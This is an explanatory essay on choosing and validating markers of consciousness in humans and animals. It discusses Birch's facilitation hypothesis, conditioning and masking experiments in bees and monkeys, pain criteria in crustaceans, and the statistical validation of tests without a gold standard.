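Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, proposes choosing functional markers by experimenting on people. He starts from the facilitation hypothesis, the claim that consciously perceiving a stimulus aids a cluster of cognitive abilities in relation to it, compared with unconsciously perceiving the same stimulus in an equally difficult task. The hypothesis therefore concerns the effect of consciousness separately from any effect of a stronger signal.

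The hypothesis commits researchers to much less than a theory of consciousness. Supporters of the workspace theory can accept it, and so can people who think consciousness arises in the midbrain or before information spreads through the brain, since an early stage can still supply later ones with richer information. Birch therefore calls the approach theory-light. A theory-heavy approach would apply a finished theory of human consciousness to animals, which raises problems of validation. A theory-neutral approach would collect resemblances between animals and humans without a theory, but would give researchers no principled way to discount the learned avoidance that scientists have found even in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain.

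Some views conflict with the facilitation hypothesis. Epiphenomenalists hold that experience has no effects. Birch replies that people can report what they perceive consciously and can't report what they perceive unconsciously, which is hard to explain if experience never influences anything. A related view is that experience can cause reports but nothing else. In Birch's dialogue *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (2025), a character answers both views by arguing that people return to a museum because they enjoyed the last visit, so experience affects learning and decisions as well as speech. The sceptic in the dialogue replies that science should not admit such first-person evidence, and mentions a blindsight patient who walked down a corridor avoiding obstacles while reporting no vision. That case is a good reason not to treat complex visually guided behaviour as a marker, but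 it does not count against the facilitation hypothesis, under which researchers look at the things people fail to do when they lack conscious vision.

Birch expects a cluster of abilities because conscious perception is supposed to help with many of them. If it disappears, all the abilities it supports should weaken together, whereas abilities that merely accompanied it would not be expected to. The same abilities should also occur together as an individual grows up and ages, between members of a species, and across species. A cluster is also better evidence than a single ability, because a critic can always imagine an unconscious mechanism for one ability but finds it harder to do so for several unrelated abilities that come and go together. Like Bayne and Shea, Birch compares markers to the symptoms of a disease.

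### Trace conditioning

The first candidate is a form of classical conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. Memory researchers Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a sound followed by a puff of air to the eye. After enough pairings, people blink before the puff arrives. In delay conditioning, the sound is still playing when the puff comes. In trace conditioning, the sound stops half a second to a second before the puff, so the learner has to connect the two across a gap.

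In Clark and Squire's 1998 experiment, people heard two sounds, only one of which predicted the puff, and then filled in a questionnaire about what they had noticed. Those who had not worked out the relationship learned in the delay version but not in the trace version, though the trace condition had only seven aware and seven unaware people. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, Clark and Squire (1999) manipulated awareness by giving some people a distracting task and explaining the relationship to others beforehand. Distracted people who did not notice the relationship showed the same pattern. Similarly, according to *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state*, patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides typically fail at trace conditioning but can manage delay conditioning.

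Other laboratories have confirmed that trace conditioning is associated with awareness, but many find that delay conditioning is too. In *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans*, two experiments using Clark and Squire's procedure produced learning only in people who had noticed the relationship between the stimuli, in both trace and delay conditioning. Squire's group suggested that distinguishing two sounds may sometimes involve conscious memory, and that a single sound would be a purer test of automatic learning.

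Lovibond's group (2013), in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, tested 166 students using a single tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. Almost everyone quickly notices the relationship when there is only one sound, so the researchers disguised it. Participants believed that they were matching the volume of the tone to that of spoken letters, and on half the trials they received either a puff without a tone or nothing at all. Those who still noticed the relationship blinked in anticipation much more than the others, whether or not there was a gap between tone and puff. Under the stricter definition of "unaware", unaware people showed no reliable conditioning with or without the gap. Li, Menger and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency Awareness and Fear Conditioning*, found the same for learned fear in 895 people. Depending on the procedure, between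 47 and 96 per cent noticed which stimulus predicted the unpleasant one, and only they showed a conditioned response.

Birch rightly points out that trace conditioning can still depend on awareness even if delay conditioning does too. But if delay conditioning does depend on awareness, the marker would be harder to use in animals, because researchers need a simple kind of learning that survives without consciousness to show that a stimulus was still processed. And if simple conditioning required consciousness, then conditioning in very simple organisms would count as evidence that they are conscious. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a paper on fish pain, lists reports of simple conditioning in single-celled *Paramecia*, in cats lacking a midbrain and forebrain, and in people responding to masked images. The human reports conflict with Li and colleagues' result, and nobody has yet reconciled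 the two literatures.

These experiments also concern a different kind of awareness from the one in Birch's hypothesis. Everyone heard the tone, but some people did not know that it predicted the puff. *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) came closer to testing conscious perception. Volunteers were shown a symbol and decided whether to approach it. Approaching won or lost a token, depending on the symbol. With visible symbols, the 25 people analysed learned easily, scoring 2.90 on a measure where 0 means no ability to tell the good symbol from the bad one. With masked symbols they scored 0.03. Even people who had learned the rule with visible symbols could not apply it once the symbols were masked. An influential 2008 experiment had found learning with masked symbols, but Skora and colleagues cite several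 failures to replicate it.

Some people who seem to be unconscious also show evidence of trace conditioning. The paper on pain anticipation mentions reports of it under anaesthesia and in sleep. *Fishnition*, a paper on fish cognition, doubts the link between trace conditioning and consciousness partly because trace conditioning also occurs in vegetative patients and with masked stimuli. Some of those patients may have been covertly conscious, and sleepers may dream, so these cases are weaker evidence against the marker than they look, but they still suggest that its specificity is well short of perfect.

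### Rapid reversal learning

The second candidate is learning quickly that the meaning of a familiar cue has changed. In the first experiment in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness* (Travers, Frith and Shea, 2017), 28 people pressed a button to show whether an X had appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before each X, an arrow pointed left or right. In one block of 100 trials, it pointed to the correct side 75 per cent of the time, and in another block, to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time. Nobody told the participants when the rule changed. In half the experiment, the arrow stayed on screen for 400 milliseconds, and in the other half for 33, followed by a mask made of both arrows superimposed.

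People still responded faster when the X appeared where a masked arrow had pointed. But this advantage was the same size in both blocks, so they had not adjusted to the change. With visible arrows, the advantage was clear when the arrows were mostly right and disappeared when they were mostly wrong. When asked afterwards which way the masked arrows had pointed, people were correct 50 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing. In a second experiment, people moved their eyes to the target, and the arrow's reliability varied between 50, 69 and 88 per cent. Again, only people who saw the arrows adapted.

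The term "reversal learning" overstates the first result. People who saw the misleading arrows stopped relying on them, but on average they did not learn to expect the X on the opposite side, which would have been more useful. The comparison also falls short of what the facilitation hypothesis requires, because the visible arrows lasted twelve times as long as the masked ones. This gave people more time to prepare a response, which might explain part of the difference. A near-threshold design would be a better test.

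Several earlier studies had found that people adapt to masked cues. Travers and colleagues reply that in most of these, a considerable share of participants could partly see the cues, and that, to their knowledge, none of the studies tested whether adaptation was related to how well people could identify the cues. Their own data were about three times as probable if there was no unconscious adaptation as if there was some, which is moderate evidence against it. They also tested learning only over 100 trials at a time, so slow unconscious reversal remains possible. This possibility matters because the fish-pain paper reports that cats without a midbrain or forebrain learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and later slowly learned the reversal.

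### Cross-modal learning

The third candidate is learning associations between stimuli from different senses, such as a smell and a sound. The workspace theory gives a reason to expect a link with consciousness, since information from separate senses has to be brought together. But Birch claims only that such learning is faster and more reliable when people perceive the stimuli consciously.

The main evidence comes from the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips form one syllable changes the syllable people hear. In a 2012 experiment, Palmer and Ramsey kept the moving lips out of awareness with flash suppression, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye prevents a person from seeing the image shown to the other. The McGurk effect disappeared when the lips were suppressed. They concluded that a sense must be conscious to influence another, but the sense it influences need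 not be. But adults already combine sight and sound in this way, so the experiment shows little about learning a new association.

Scott, Samaha and colleagues (2018) tested learning directly and found that people could associate a sound with an image when both were below the threshold of awareness. Nicholas Shea objected that the sound was a spoken name and the researchers excluded only people who recognised it, so the analysis would have included anyone who consciously heard a noise without making out the name. Birch considered the evidence inconclusive in 2020. Skora and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the 2018 study, still cited it in 2024 as a sign that people can form simple associations without awareness. This evidence, though disputed, makes cross-modal learning the weakest of the three candidates, although researchers may yet find that some demanding version of it depends on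 consciousness.

### Looking for the cluster in bees

Birch then looked for the same three abilities in bees and found partial evidence for each.

| Ability | What bees have done | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | Honey bees associate an odour with sugar that arrives about 5 seconds later | Whether they learn the length of the gap, and whether some odour lingers |
| Rapid reversal learning | Bees learn in fewer than 100 trials that two colours have swapped meanings | Whether a mask would stop them |
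| Cross-modal learning | Bumblebees trained on a cross-shaped pattern of scent then prefer crosses by sight | Whether they learn the connection or are born with it |

The gap matters in the first row because Clark and Squire's volunteers had to time their blink as well as connect two events. Bumblebees can time an interval. In a 2006 experiment, they waited until about a third of the way through a gap of 6, 12 or 36 seconds before sticking out their tongues for a second reward. But the signal that started the interval was food, so this was not trace conditioning either. *Analysis of fast calcium dynamics of honey bee olfactory coding* reports a more recent experiment in which between 70 and 90 per cent of honey bees learned an odour when sugar arrived within four seconds of the odour's start. When the sugar arrived seven seconds after the start, once the odour had gone, learning was weak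 and the bees did not respond specifically to the trained odour.

*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews a much wider range of work. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Do Insects Experience Consciousness?*, the review covers more than a century of research and considers whether insects have elements of subjective experience. Even if bees had every ability on a longer list, that would not be enough for Birch's purposes, because a critic could accept that consciousness helps humans with each ability and still suppose that bees do the same things without it.

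To meet this objection, Birch proposes masking the stimuli. Researchers would first find a masking procedure that stops a bee from learning across a gap but leaves delay conditioning intact. They would then apply it, with the same settings, to reversal and cross-modal learning. If all the demanding abilities failed together while the simple ones survived, the best explanation might be that masking had made the stimulus unconscious and that the failed abilities depended on consciousness. Because a bee cannot report that it saw nothing, neither claim has independent support at the outset, but this pattern would support both.

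This is a clever way round the lack of reports, but task difficulty could also explain the pattern. A mask that merely weakened a signal could ruin performance on the harder tasks while leaving enough information for simple learning. Researchers could guard against this by making a simple task as difficult as the others, for instance by using two very similar colours. They could also vary the delay of the mask in small steps, since a sudden collapse of every ability at the same delay would be harder to attribute to a gradually weakening signal.

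According to *Representational markers of consciousness*, even a perfect result could mislead, because experience and the abilities might be separate effects of a common cause. Higher-order theories, for example, hold that a perception becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as having it. In humans, a strong signal might produce both that representation and flexible learning. In an animal that lacked the representation, the mask would still abolish the learning, even though the animal had no conscious experience of the stimulus. Theories that place consciousness in feedback within sensory areas create the opposite problem, since an animal could have experiences without any of the abilities. The facilitation hypothesis is therefore less neutral between theories than Birch claims. A positive result would still raise the probability of consciousness for anyone who gives some credence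 to theories on which experience produces the abilities.

The cluster needs the same test in humans. The evidence for the three abilities comes from separate experiments, on different people, with different ways of preventing awareness. At best, these experiments show that each ability depends on consciousness in some conditions. To show a cluster, researchers would have to mask one stimulus in one group of people and find that all three abilities disappear together.

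### Masking in monkeys

*Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to Birch's test with animals. The researchers looked for a task in which conscious and unconscious perception push behaviour in opposite directions. If a mask only weakens a useful cue, performance should fall no lower than chance. Performance below chance shows that the masked cue still affects behaviour, but in a different way.

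*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* describes a task that was first tried on 36 people. A star appeared at one of two treasure chests on a screen, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was easy to see, people quickly learned to choose the opposite chest. When a mask followed the star after 17 or 33 milliseconds, they reported not seeing it and did worse than chance, because the flash drew them to the wrong chest. Monkeys behaved in the same way. They learned the rule with visible stars, but with masked ones they chose correctly only 43.5 per cent of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. In another version, the monkeys had to look at a target on the side opposite the cue, and long cues made them faster while very brief ones made them slower.

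Ben-Haim and colleagues describe this as a double dissociation and as strong support for two modes of awareness in monkeys. Robert Hampton, a psychologist who studies monkey memory, disagreed in a commentary, *Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?* (2021). A double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two different outcomes, but the experimenters varied only the duration of the cue in a single kind of task. Hampton also thought the work was less novel than they claimed, because monkeys with damage to the visual cortex had already shown something like blindsight, pointing to a stimulus that they failed to report on another measure.

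Hampton's more serious complaint is that nobody has explained why looking away from a star should require consciousness when people can learn grammatical patterns and complex movements without it. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, proposes an explanation that doesn't involve consciousness. Animals innately tend to look towards a sudden flash. A clearly noticeable stimulus can enter working memory, which allows learned behaviour to override that tendency, but a faint one cannot. This accounts for all the monkeys' results, whether or not noticing the star feels like anything to them.

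Gutfreund also calls the argument circular, because the researchers validated the test on humans who could report, and whether an animal that responds like a human also feels like one was the original question. But using human reports to learn what a pattern of behaviour indicates, and then looking for that pattern in animals, is a risky inference rather than a circular one. Gutfreund's alternative explanation is the better criticism, and testing Birch's cluster of abilities could help address it. A further experiment could use the same brief, masked star to test whether it also prevents monkeys from learning across a time gap or adjusting when an association is reversed, while they still learn a simple association with it. Ben-Haim and colleagues tested only one ability, so their result is a promising first part of the case.

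Other researchers have used faint stimuli instead of masks. In a 2020 study, Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to signal whether they had seen a faint light. A cue after a delay told the birds which response meant "seen", so they could not prepare a movement in advance. The activity of some neurons in a part of the forebrain followed the crow's eventual answer, not just the presence of the light. Nieder's group called this a neural correlate of sensory consciousness. Gutfreund objects that any animal that decides on uncertain evidence must have brain activity that follows its decision, and that earlier researchers had found similar activity in other species without calling it consciousness. The objection has force, because a single decision with no unconscious condition for comparison can't show whether the neurons reflect conscious experience or only the decision.

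### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a very demanding kind of learning, unlimited associative learning, as a marker of consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, such as a particular colour with a particular shape, and about new sequences of its own actions. It can also build on what it already knows, link events separated in time, and revise the value it gives to something when circumstances change. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that this requires several features that many scientists already associate with consciousness, including attention, the binding of features into objects, memory over time and a way of evaluating outcomes. Because most vertebrates, some arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses appear to learn this way, Ginsburg and Jablonka place the origin of consciousness around the Cambrian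 period, over 500 million years ago. *Consciousness at sea*, a 2025 paper, objects that without a theoretical basis there is little reason to think such a feature is a reliable marker. Ginsburg and Jablonka's list of features provides a basis, but someone who thinks a system could have every feature on the list and feel nothing will not accept the marker. Birch's masking test could also help, by showing whether the parts of unlimited associative learning fail together.

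### Markers of pain

The abilities discussed so far concern perceiving and learning, but questions of law and animal welfare mostly depend on whether an animal can suffer. In 2021 Birch led a review of the evidence about cephalopods and decapod crustaceans (the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps) for the British government. The review used a framework of eight criteria, which Andrew Crump, Birch and colleagues also set out in a journal article in 2022.

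| | The animal has or shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli |
| 2 | Brain regions that combine information from different senses |
| 3 | Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions |
| 4 | Responses to harm that change with painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own regulating chemicals |
| 5 | Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward |
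| 6 | Flexible protection of an injury, such as guarding or rubbing a wound |
| 7 | Learning about harm that goes beyond growing used to it or more sensitive to it |
| 8 | Signs of valuing a painkiller when injured |

The first criterion matters because an animal needs some way to detect harm, but nociception can occur without pain, as with the hand on the hot stove. The later criteria concern signs that the harm affects the whole animal's priorities. The eighth is the hardest to satisfy. Animals could meet it if, for instance, injured ones came to prefer the place where they received an anaesthetic and uninjured ones did not.

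Crump and colleagues first rate their confidence that a group of animals meets each criterion, from very low to very high, based on the amount and reliability of the research. They then count the criteria that reach high or very high confidence. Five count as strong evidence of sentience and three as substantial evidence. True crabs met five. Lobsters and crayfish met three, as did the group that includes hermit crabs. Octopuses met more than five in the 2021 review. In 2022 Parliament extended its animal sentience law to cephalopods and decapods. When Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied the eight criteria to insects that year, adult flies and cockroaches met six.

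The total depends partly on how much scientists have studied a species, so the difference between true crabs and hermit crabs may reflect the number of experiments as much as the animals. The count also treats the criteria as equally important and independent. An animal that has nociceptors and a brain that combines the senses will very probably have nerves connecting them, so the first three criteria together are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

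Hermit crabs show how a single criterion works. They live in empty snail shells and strongly prefer the shells of some species to those of others. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) fitted shells with wires and gave some of the crabs inside small electric shocks. Only shocked crabs left their shells, so they evidently found the shock aversive. Fewer left when they were in a preferred species of shell. A fixed reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell, so the crabs must combine information about the shock with information about what they would lose by leaving.

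Most of the shocked crabs stayed in their shells. When the researchers later offered them a new shell, they were more likely to approach and enter it than crabs that had received no shock. They also approached it sooner and inspected it for less time. The shock therefore continued to affect the crabs after it ended, changing how they responded to a different object.

A later experiment by Barry Magee and Elwood (2016) changed the water instead of the shell, which helps address the doubt that the current reached the crab less well in some shells than in others. After a shock, crabs were less likely to abandon their shells when the water carried the smell of a predator, to which a crab without a shell would be easy prey. Gibbons and colleagues found a comparable trade-off in bumblebees, which fed more from painfully hot feeders as the sugar in the cooler ones became weaker. The bees told the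 feeders apart by learned colours, so the decision took place in the brain and not at the point of contact with the heat.

Trade-offs are good evidence against a simple reflex, but weaker evidence of pain. A mechanism that subtracts the value of the shell from the strength of the shock, and makes the crab leave when the result passes a threshold, would produce the same choices. This description doesn't settle whether the mechanism involves feeling. Scientists have observed trade-offs even in the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

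Birch (2020) criticised existing lists of pain markers for relying on unstated assumptions about what conscious pain is for, and the 2021 criteria are open to the same criticism. One such assumption, which people find natural, is that pain puts harms and rewards on a common scale. The evidence for trace conditioning and reversal learning, whatever its faults, comes from comparing people who were aware of something with people who were not. The equivalent experiment for trade-offs would give people a harmful stimulus of constant strength that they sometimes feel and sometimes do not, and test whether they weigh it against a reward only when they feel it. If they weighed it just as well without feeling it, the crabs' behaviour would be a much weaker marker of pain.

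## How markers are validated without a gold standard

Researchers can ask people what they felt to find out whether they can weigh up a harm they do not feel, but they cannot ask a crab. To measure how often a marker is absent in conscious subjects or present in unconscious ones, researchers must already know which members of a group are conscious. Bayne and colleagues point out that anyone who knew this would not need the marker.

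In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel describes the problem of coordination, which is how scientists can know that a procedure measures what they intend it to measure. This problem arises for most measuring procedures during development. A supposed marker of consciousness may instead track something related, such as being awake or being able to report, and still look accurate because these usually accompany consciousness in healthy adults. Bayne and colleagues therefore classify tests by both their estimated error rates and how well researchers can justify those estimates.

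### Relying on reports, older tests and theories

Researchers most often check a new marker against signs of consciousness that nearly everyone accepts, such as verbal report, deliberate action and memory. Casarotto and colleagues, for example, set the cut-off for the perturbational complexity index using people who could say whether they had been conscious.

Bayne and Shea see two problems with relying on correlation alone. Newborns and unresponsive patients cannot report, and nobody knows how much they remember or do on purpose, so the accepted signs are hard to apply where a new marker would be most useful. Researchers could also never use a new marker to correct an old sign. If a sedated volunteer has a high complexity score and later reports no experience, the researcher has to count the score as a false alarm, even though the volunteer may have forgotten a dream.

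Researchers can also present a new test as a version of one that people already trust. Doctors accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious, so they have reason to accept that a patient who imagines tennis on request is conscious too. Bayne and colleagues call this redeployment. It is a good argument for patients, but it applies only to groups in which people trust the original test, so it gives no reason to think that a chatbot that follows commands is conscious. It also assumes that following commands is evidence of consciousness, though Bayne and colleagues are not sure this assumption needs defending.

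Researchers can also derive a marker from a theory. If the workspace theory is right, and the P3b is a trace of information entering the workspace, then the P3b is a sign of consciousness. A well-supported theory could even justify overruling a person's report. But no theory has wide support, and a marker that rests on one is as controversial as the theory. Some researchers propose combining many tests, weighting each by how much support its underlying theory has among scientists. This produces a single result, but Bayne and colleagues doubt that it would bring agreement about any particular test.

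Even if everyone agreed that the workspace theory was true of people, they would still have to decide what counts as a workspace in another animal. *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (McKilliam, 2025) discusses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of a garden snail, in which information travels widely through the central nervous system and allows the snail to coordinate its actions. Is that a workspace, or must a workspace also support planning, reasoning and the other abilities it supports in people?

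Birch's dilemma of demandingness is about how closely an animal's workspace must resemble the human one before researchers can infer that the animal is conscious. Human evidence could show at most that a workspace with all its human features is enough for consciousness. Snails and bees will fail a test that requires all those features, but they may still be conscious, since nobody has shown that every feature is necessary. Many animals will pass a test that requires less, perhaps only the wide spread of information, but the human evidence will no longer support the conclusion that they are conscious, because it came from brains that had the other features as well. Studying more healthy adults will not show how far to relax the requirement, since they all have the full set.

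Theories about which animals are conscious can leave open which human perceptions are conscious. The neuroscientist Björn Merker links consciousness to the midbrain's model of the body and its surroundings, which guides an animal's efforts to preserve itself. McKilliam notes that this theory implies insects are probably conscious but leaves open whether people consciously see things they are not attending to.

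Another objection to theory-based validation is that it is circular. Scientists test a theory partly by its predictions about who is conscious, and they need markers to check those predictions. If they justify the markers by the theory, neither has independent support. They could restrict the tests to consensus cases, but they would then have no justification for extending the results to newborns or crabs. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the circle may be harmless if scientists develop theories and markers together and use each to correct the other. McKilliam is less hopeful about theory testing, because the cases that could decide between theories are usually those where it is uncertain whether consciousness is present. Researchers have some reason to interpret these cases by their own theory, so they may end up disagreeing more than when they began.

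The quickest way to avoid the validation problem is to replace the question with one that researchers can answer, as Dehaene, Lau and Kouider proposed when they equated consciousness with global availability or metacognition. Bayne and Shea object that nobody has defined global availability precisely enough to say how to measure it in another organism. Anyone who wants to show that the new concepts cover what people meant by "consciousness" also has to validate them, which raises the original problem again.

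### Treating consciousness as a natural kind

Bayne and Shea recommend following the example of hepatitis research. Early investigators noticed that some cases came in outbreaks, which suggested spread through faecal contamination. Other cases took longer to develop and had no obvious chain of transmission, and investigators later linked these to blood transfusions. The search for an explanation for each pattern led to different viruses, which doctors could then test for directly.

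In the natural kind strategy, consciousness takes the place of the virus. Researchers begin with signs that seem to accompany consciousness, without assuming that any is infallible. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, starts from four: people say that they perceive something, pick it out when asked, use it in planning, or consciously remember it later. Someone who has lost language to a stroke may perceive something without being able to say so, but the four signs agree in a wide range of ordinary cases. Bayne and Shea would add many others, including learning new connections between stimuli.

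The researchers then check whether the signs come and go together as people fall asleep, wake up, or see a stimulus on one trial and miss it on the next. If the signs cluster more than chance would explain, some underlying property may be responsible. Once researchers have a good idea of what that property is, they can look for its other effects and use them as new markers. They can also drop any original sign that does not depend on it. Birch uses this strategy in his search for abilities that fail together when an experimenter masks a stimulus.

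Bayne and Shea use "natural kind" broadly, for any group of properties that cluster for a single reason. The reason could be a way of processing information, the electrical and chemical behaviour of neurons, or a structure that arises as the brain develops. The strategy does not assume that consciousness is physical, so a dualist can use it as long as experience reliably accompanies some physical property. It also leaves open whether every being is either conscious or not, because biological kinds often have borderline cases and consciousness may have them too.

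### Thermometers and reports

Virus tests eventually gave doctors something better than the old signs. Consciousness researchers are more like the scientists who developed the first thermometers, who had only their own sensations to start from. In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel follows the historian Hasok Chang's account of how those scientists overcame this limitation.

Scientists first trusted thermoscopes, instruments that showed changes in temperature without a numerical scale, because they agreed with touch in ordinary cases. But touch sometimes contradicts itself. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. It cannot be both, and thermoscopes did not contradict themselves in this way. They were therefore as accurate as touch where touch was reliable, and more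 accurate in at least some cases where it was not.

Michel uses this history against sceptics such as the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, who argues that researchers cannot check reports of experience because they have no other way to investigate it. According to Michel, they can compare reports with how well people respond to a stimulus. He defends two principles, both of which allow exceptions:

- The better people see something, in the sense of taking in information they can use, the more likely they are to be conscious of it.
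- People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

In most conditions, a good method of collecting reports should give results that follow accuracy. But people with blindsight respond accurately to things they say they cannot see, and by the principle about self-knowledge, this is a reason to distrust accuracy as a marker of consciousness in their case. A reporting method that matches accuracy in ordinary conditions and also fits what blindsight patients say is therefore better than accuracy alone. Michel claims only that nothing about consciousness rules out such a method, not that researchers have already perfected one.

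Researchers can also calibrate a method by predicting how it would go wrong. In a 2010 experiment, Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan briefly showed volunteers a string of letters, followed by a mask. They judged whether the letters formed a word, then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. A bet gives people a reason to judge carefully and is less open to interpretation than words such as "clearly seen". But people who hate losing money may bet low even when they are fairly confident.

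Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal gambler as accurate as their volunteers would bet, and how a gambler who cared more about losses than gains would bet. The volunteers bet like the loss-averse gambler. The researchers could estimate how much loss aversion distorted each person's bets, and others later designed versions of the task meant to reduce the problem.

Critics doubt that this approach will work in general. Schwitzgebel describes introspection as "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti", too tangled to model. Michel replies that researchers need to model only the errors that push results in a consistent direction. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, cancel out over many trials, and some personal biases cancel out over many people. The reply works for laboratory experiments, but averaging over people does not help a doctor who must decide about one patient.

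In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam agrees with Michel that researchers can correct reports but thinks the bucket argument is incomplete. In the bucket case, one sensation contradicts another, so touch is discredited before anyone looks at a thermometer. Blindsight patients, however, consistently deny seeing anything, so their reports do not contradict each other. People also arguably came to associate accurate responses with consciousness by noticing the connection in their own experience. If so, it is not obvious how a measure they trust because of introspection could be used to correct introspection.

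McKilliam answers with a second example. One bucket of water feels cold and another feels warm, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The sensations do not contradict each other, since two buckets could easily differ in temperature. But the thermometer and touch have agreed so often that they probably respond to the same thing. If nobody can find a fault in this reading, the best explanation is that touch was wrong. We can therefore trust a derived measure over the one it was derived from when this makes the best sense of all the evidence.

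Mental imagery shows how this might work with consciousness. Most people who picture a scene report something like faint seeing, while people with aphantasia report no visual experience at all. Researchers have found physical differences between the two groups:

- Imagining a red or green grid makes that grid more likely to appear first in binocular rivalry, but hardly at all in people with aphantasia.
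- Reading frightening stories has much less effect on the skin's electrical conductance in people with aphantasia, although frightening pictures affect them normally.
- The pupils of people who report imagery respond to the brightness of what they imagine. The pupils of people with aphantasia respond only to what they actually see.

If someone reports vivid imagery but shows none of these effects, and nobody can find anything wrong with the tests, McKilliam would conclude that the person is probably mistaken. Someone who shows all the effects but denies having imagery is harder to interpret, because the imagery might be unconscious. McKilliam suggests looking for other evidence that some people have only unconscious imagery. If a thorough search found no such group, a mistaken report would be the better explanation. The existing evidence is not entirely consistent, since people who report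 little imagery still take longer to compare two shapes when they have to mentally rotate one further.

### Working outwards from consensus cases

Bayne and colleagues turn the natural kind strategy into a staged procedure. Researchers first apply several C-tests to people who can report their experiences, then give high credence to the tests that agree with one another and with the reports. Next, they apply the same tests to a neighbouring population, such as unresponsive patients, and add new tests suited to that group. They use the patterns of agreement to revise their credence in each test for the new population, and sometimes for the original one. They start from these revised credences when they test populations less like healthy adults.

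Bayne and colleagues illustrate this with five tests. The example below uses invented figures but follows the pattern they describe in two of their imaginary populations, here taken to be unresponsive patients and infants. Tests A to D are each right 95 per cent of the time in adults who can report. Test E is new, and researchers cannot use it with those adults.

| Pair of tests | Agreement in patients | Agreement in infants |
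|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 50% |
| A and D | 82% | 50% |
| B and D | 74% | 82% |
| B and C | 50% | 74% |
| C and D | 50% | 74% |
| A and C | 50% | 50% |
| E and any other | 50% | 50% |

Suppose that each test is equally reliable with conscious and unconscious individuals, and that different tests make their mistakes independently. Two tests agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, then:

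agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

If two tests are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 82 per cent of cases (both are right in 81 per cent and both are wrong in 1 per cent). A test that is no better than tossing a coin agrees with any other test half the time.

With one pair of tests, nobody could work out which was the better. With three, it is possible. Let *d* be twice the agreement between two tests, minus one. For test A in the patients:

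(2*a* − 1)² = *d*(A and B) × *d*(A and D) ÷ *d*(B and D) = 0.48 × 0.64 ÷ 0.48 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so A has an accuracy of 0.9, assuming it does better than chance. The same calculation gives the accuracy of the other tests.

| Test | Adults who can report | Patients | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
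| E | not usable | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even without knowing which patients or infants were conscious, researchers should now have more confidence in using test D outside the consensus cases, and also in test B, with some allowance for error in patients. Test A works well in patients but fails in infants. If it requires an understanding of language, that failure is expected, and researchers can stop using it with infants without trusting it less elsewhere. If there is no obvious reason why test C should fail in patients, its success in healthy adults may have come from something that usually accompanies consciousness, such as the ability to pay attention for long periods. Researchers might then trust it less even in adults. Test E could in principle be the only one that detects consciousness, but several unrelated tests are unlikely to agree so often by accident.

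This form of validation depends on the tests having different weaknesses. If A, B and D all used sounds, a conscious patient with damaged hearing would fail all three, and their agreement would make them look more accurate than they are. Bayne and colleagues emphasise independent tests for this reason. Independence is hard to establish in patients because one injury can impair hearing, attention and movement together.

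The approach also applies when one person's test results conflict. Bayne and colleagues consider a patient who imagines things on command but shows no sign of following a story. The first step is to check that the story test suits the patient, since failing it is not evidence about consciousness if the patient cannot hear the soundtrack. If the test is suitable, the next step is to consider each test's likely errors. Suppose that the imagery test has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.97, and the story test a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9. From a prior of 15 per cent, passing the imagery test raises the probability of consciousness to about 70 per cent. Failing the story test then lowers it to about 57 per cent, if the tests' errors are independent. The probability stays above half because unconscious people rarely pass the imagery test, while failing the story test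 is common even among conscious people.

### Which population should come next?

*To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, by Brown, Paul and Birch, accepts the natural kind strategy but argues for including many animals from the first phase. Finding a cluster requires variety, and researchers can test animals of many species and ages for learning, decisions that weigh feelings against other information, planning, metacognition and dreamlike states during sleep. They can combine many of these tests with masking.

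Brown and colleagues also criticise a chart in the 2024 review by Bayne and colleagues that shows which tests might work in which populations. The chart lists the perturbational complexity index as potentially usable with xenobots and AI systems but not with birds, and covert command following as having better prospects in AI than in monkeys. It omits almost all the tests that animal researchers use. The one it includes is unlimited associative learning, which Brown and colleagues consider a hypothesis that several learning abilities share a mechanism rather than a single test.

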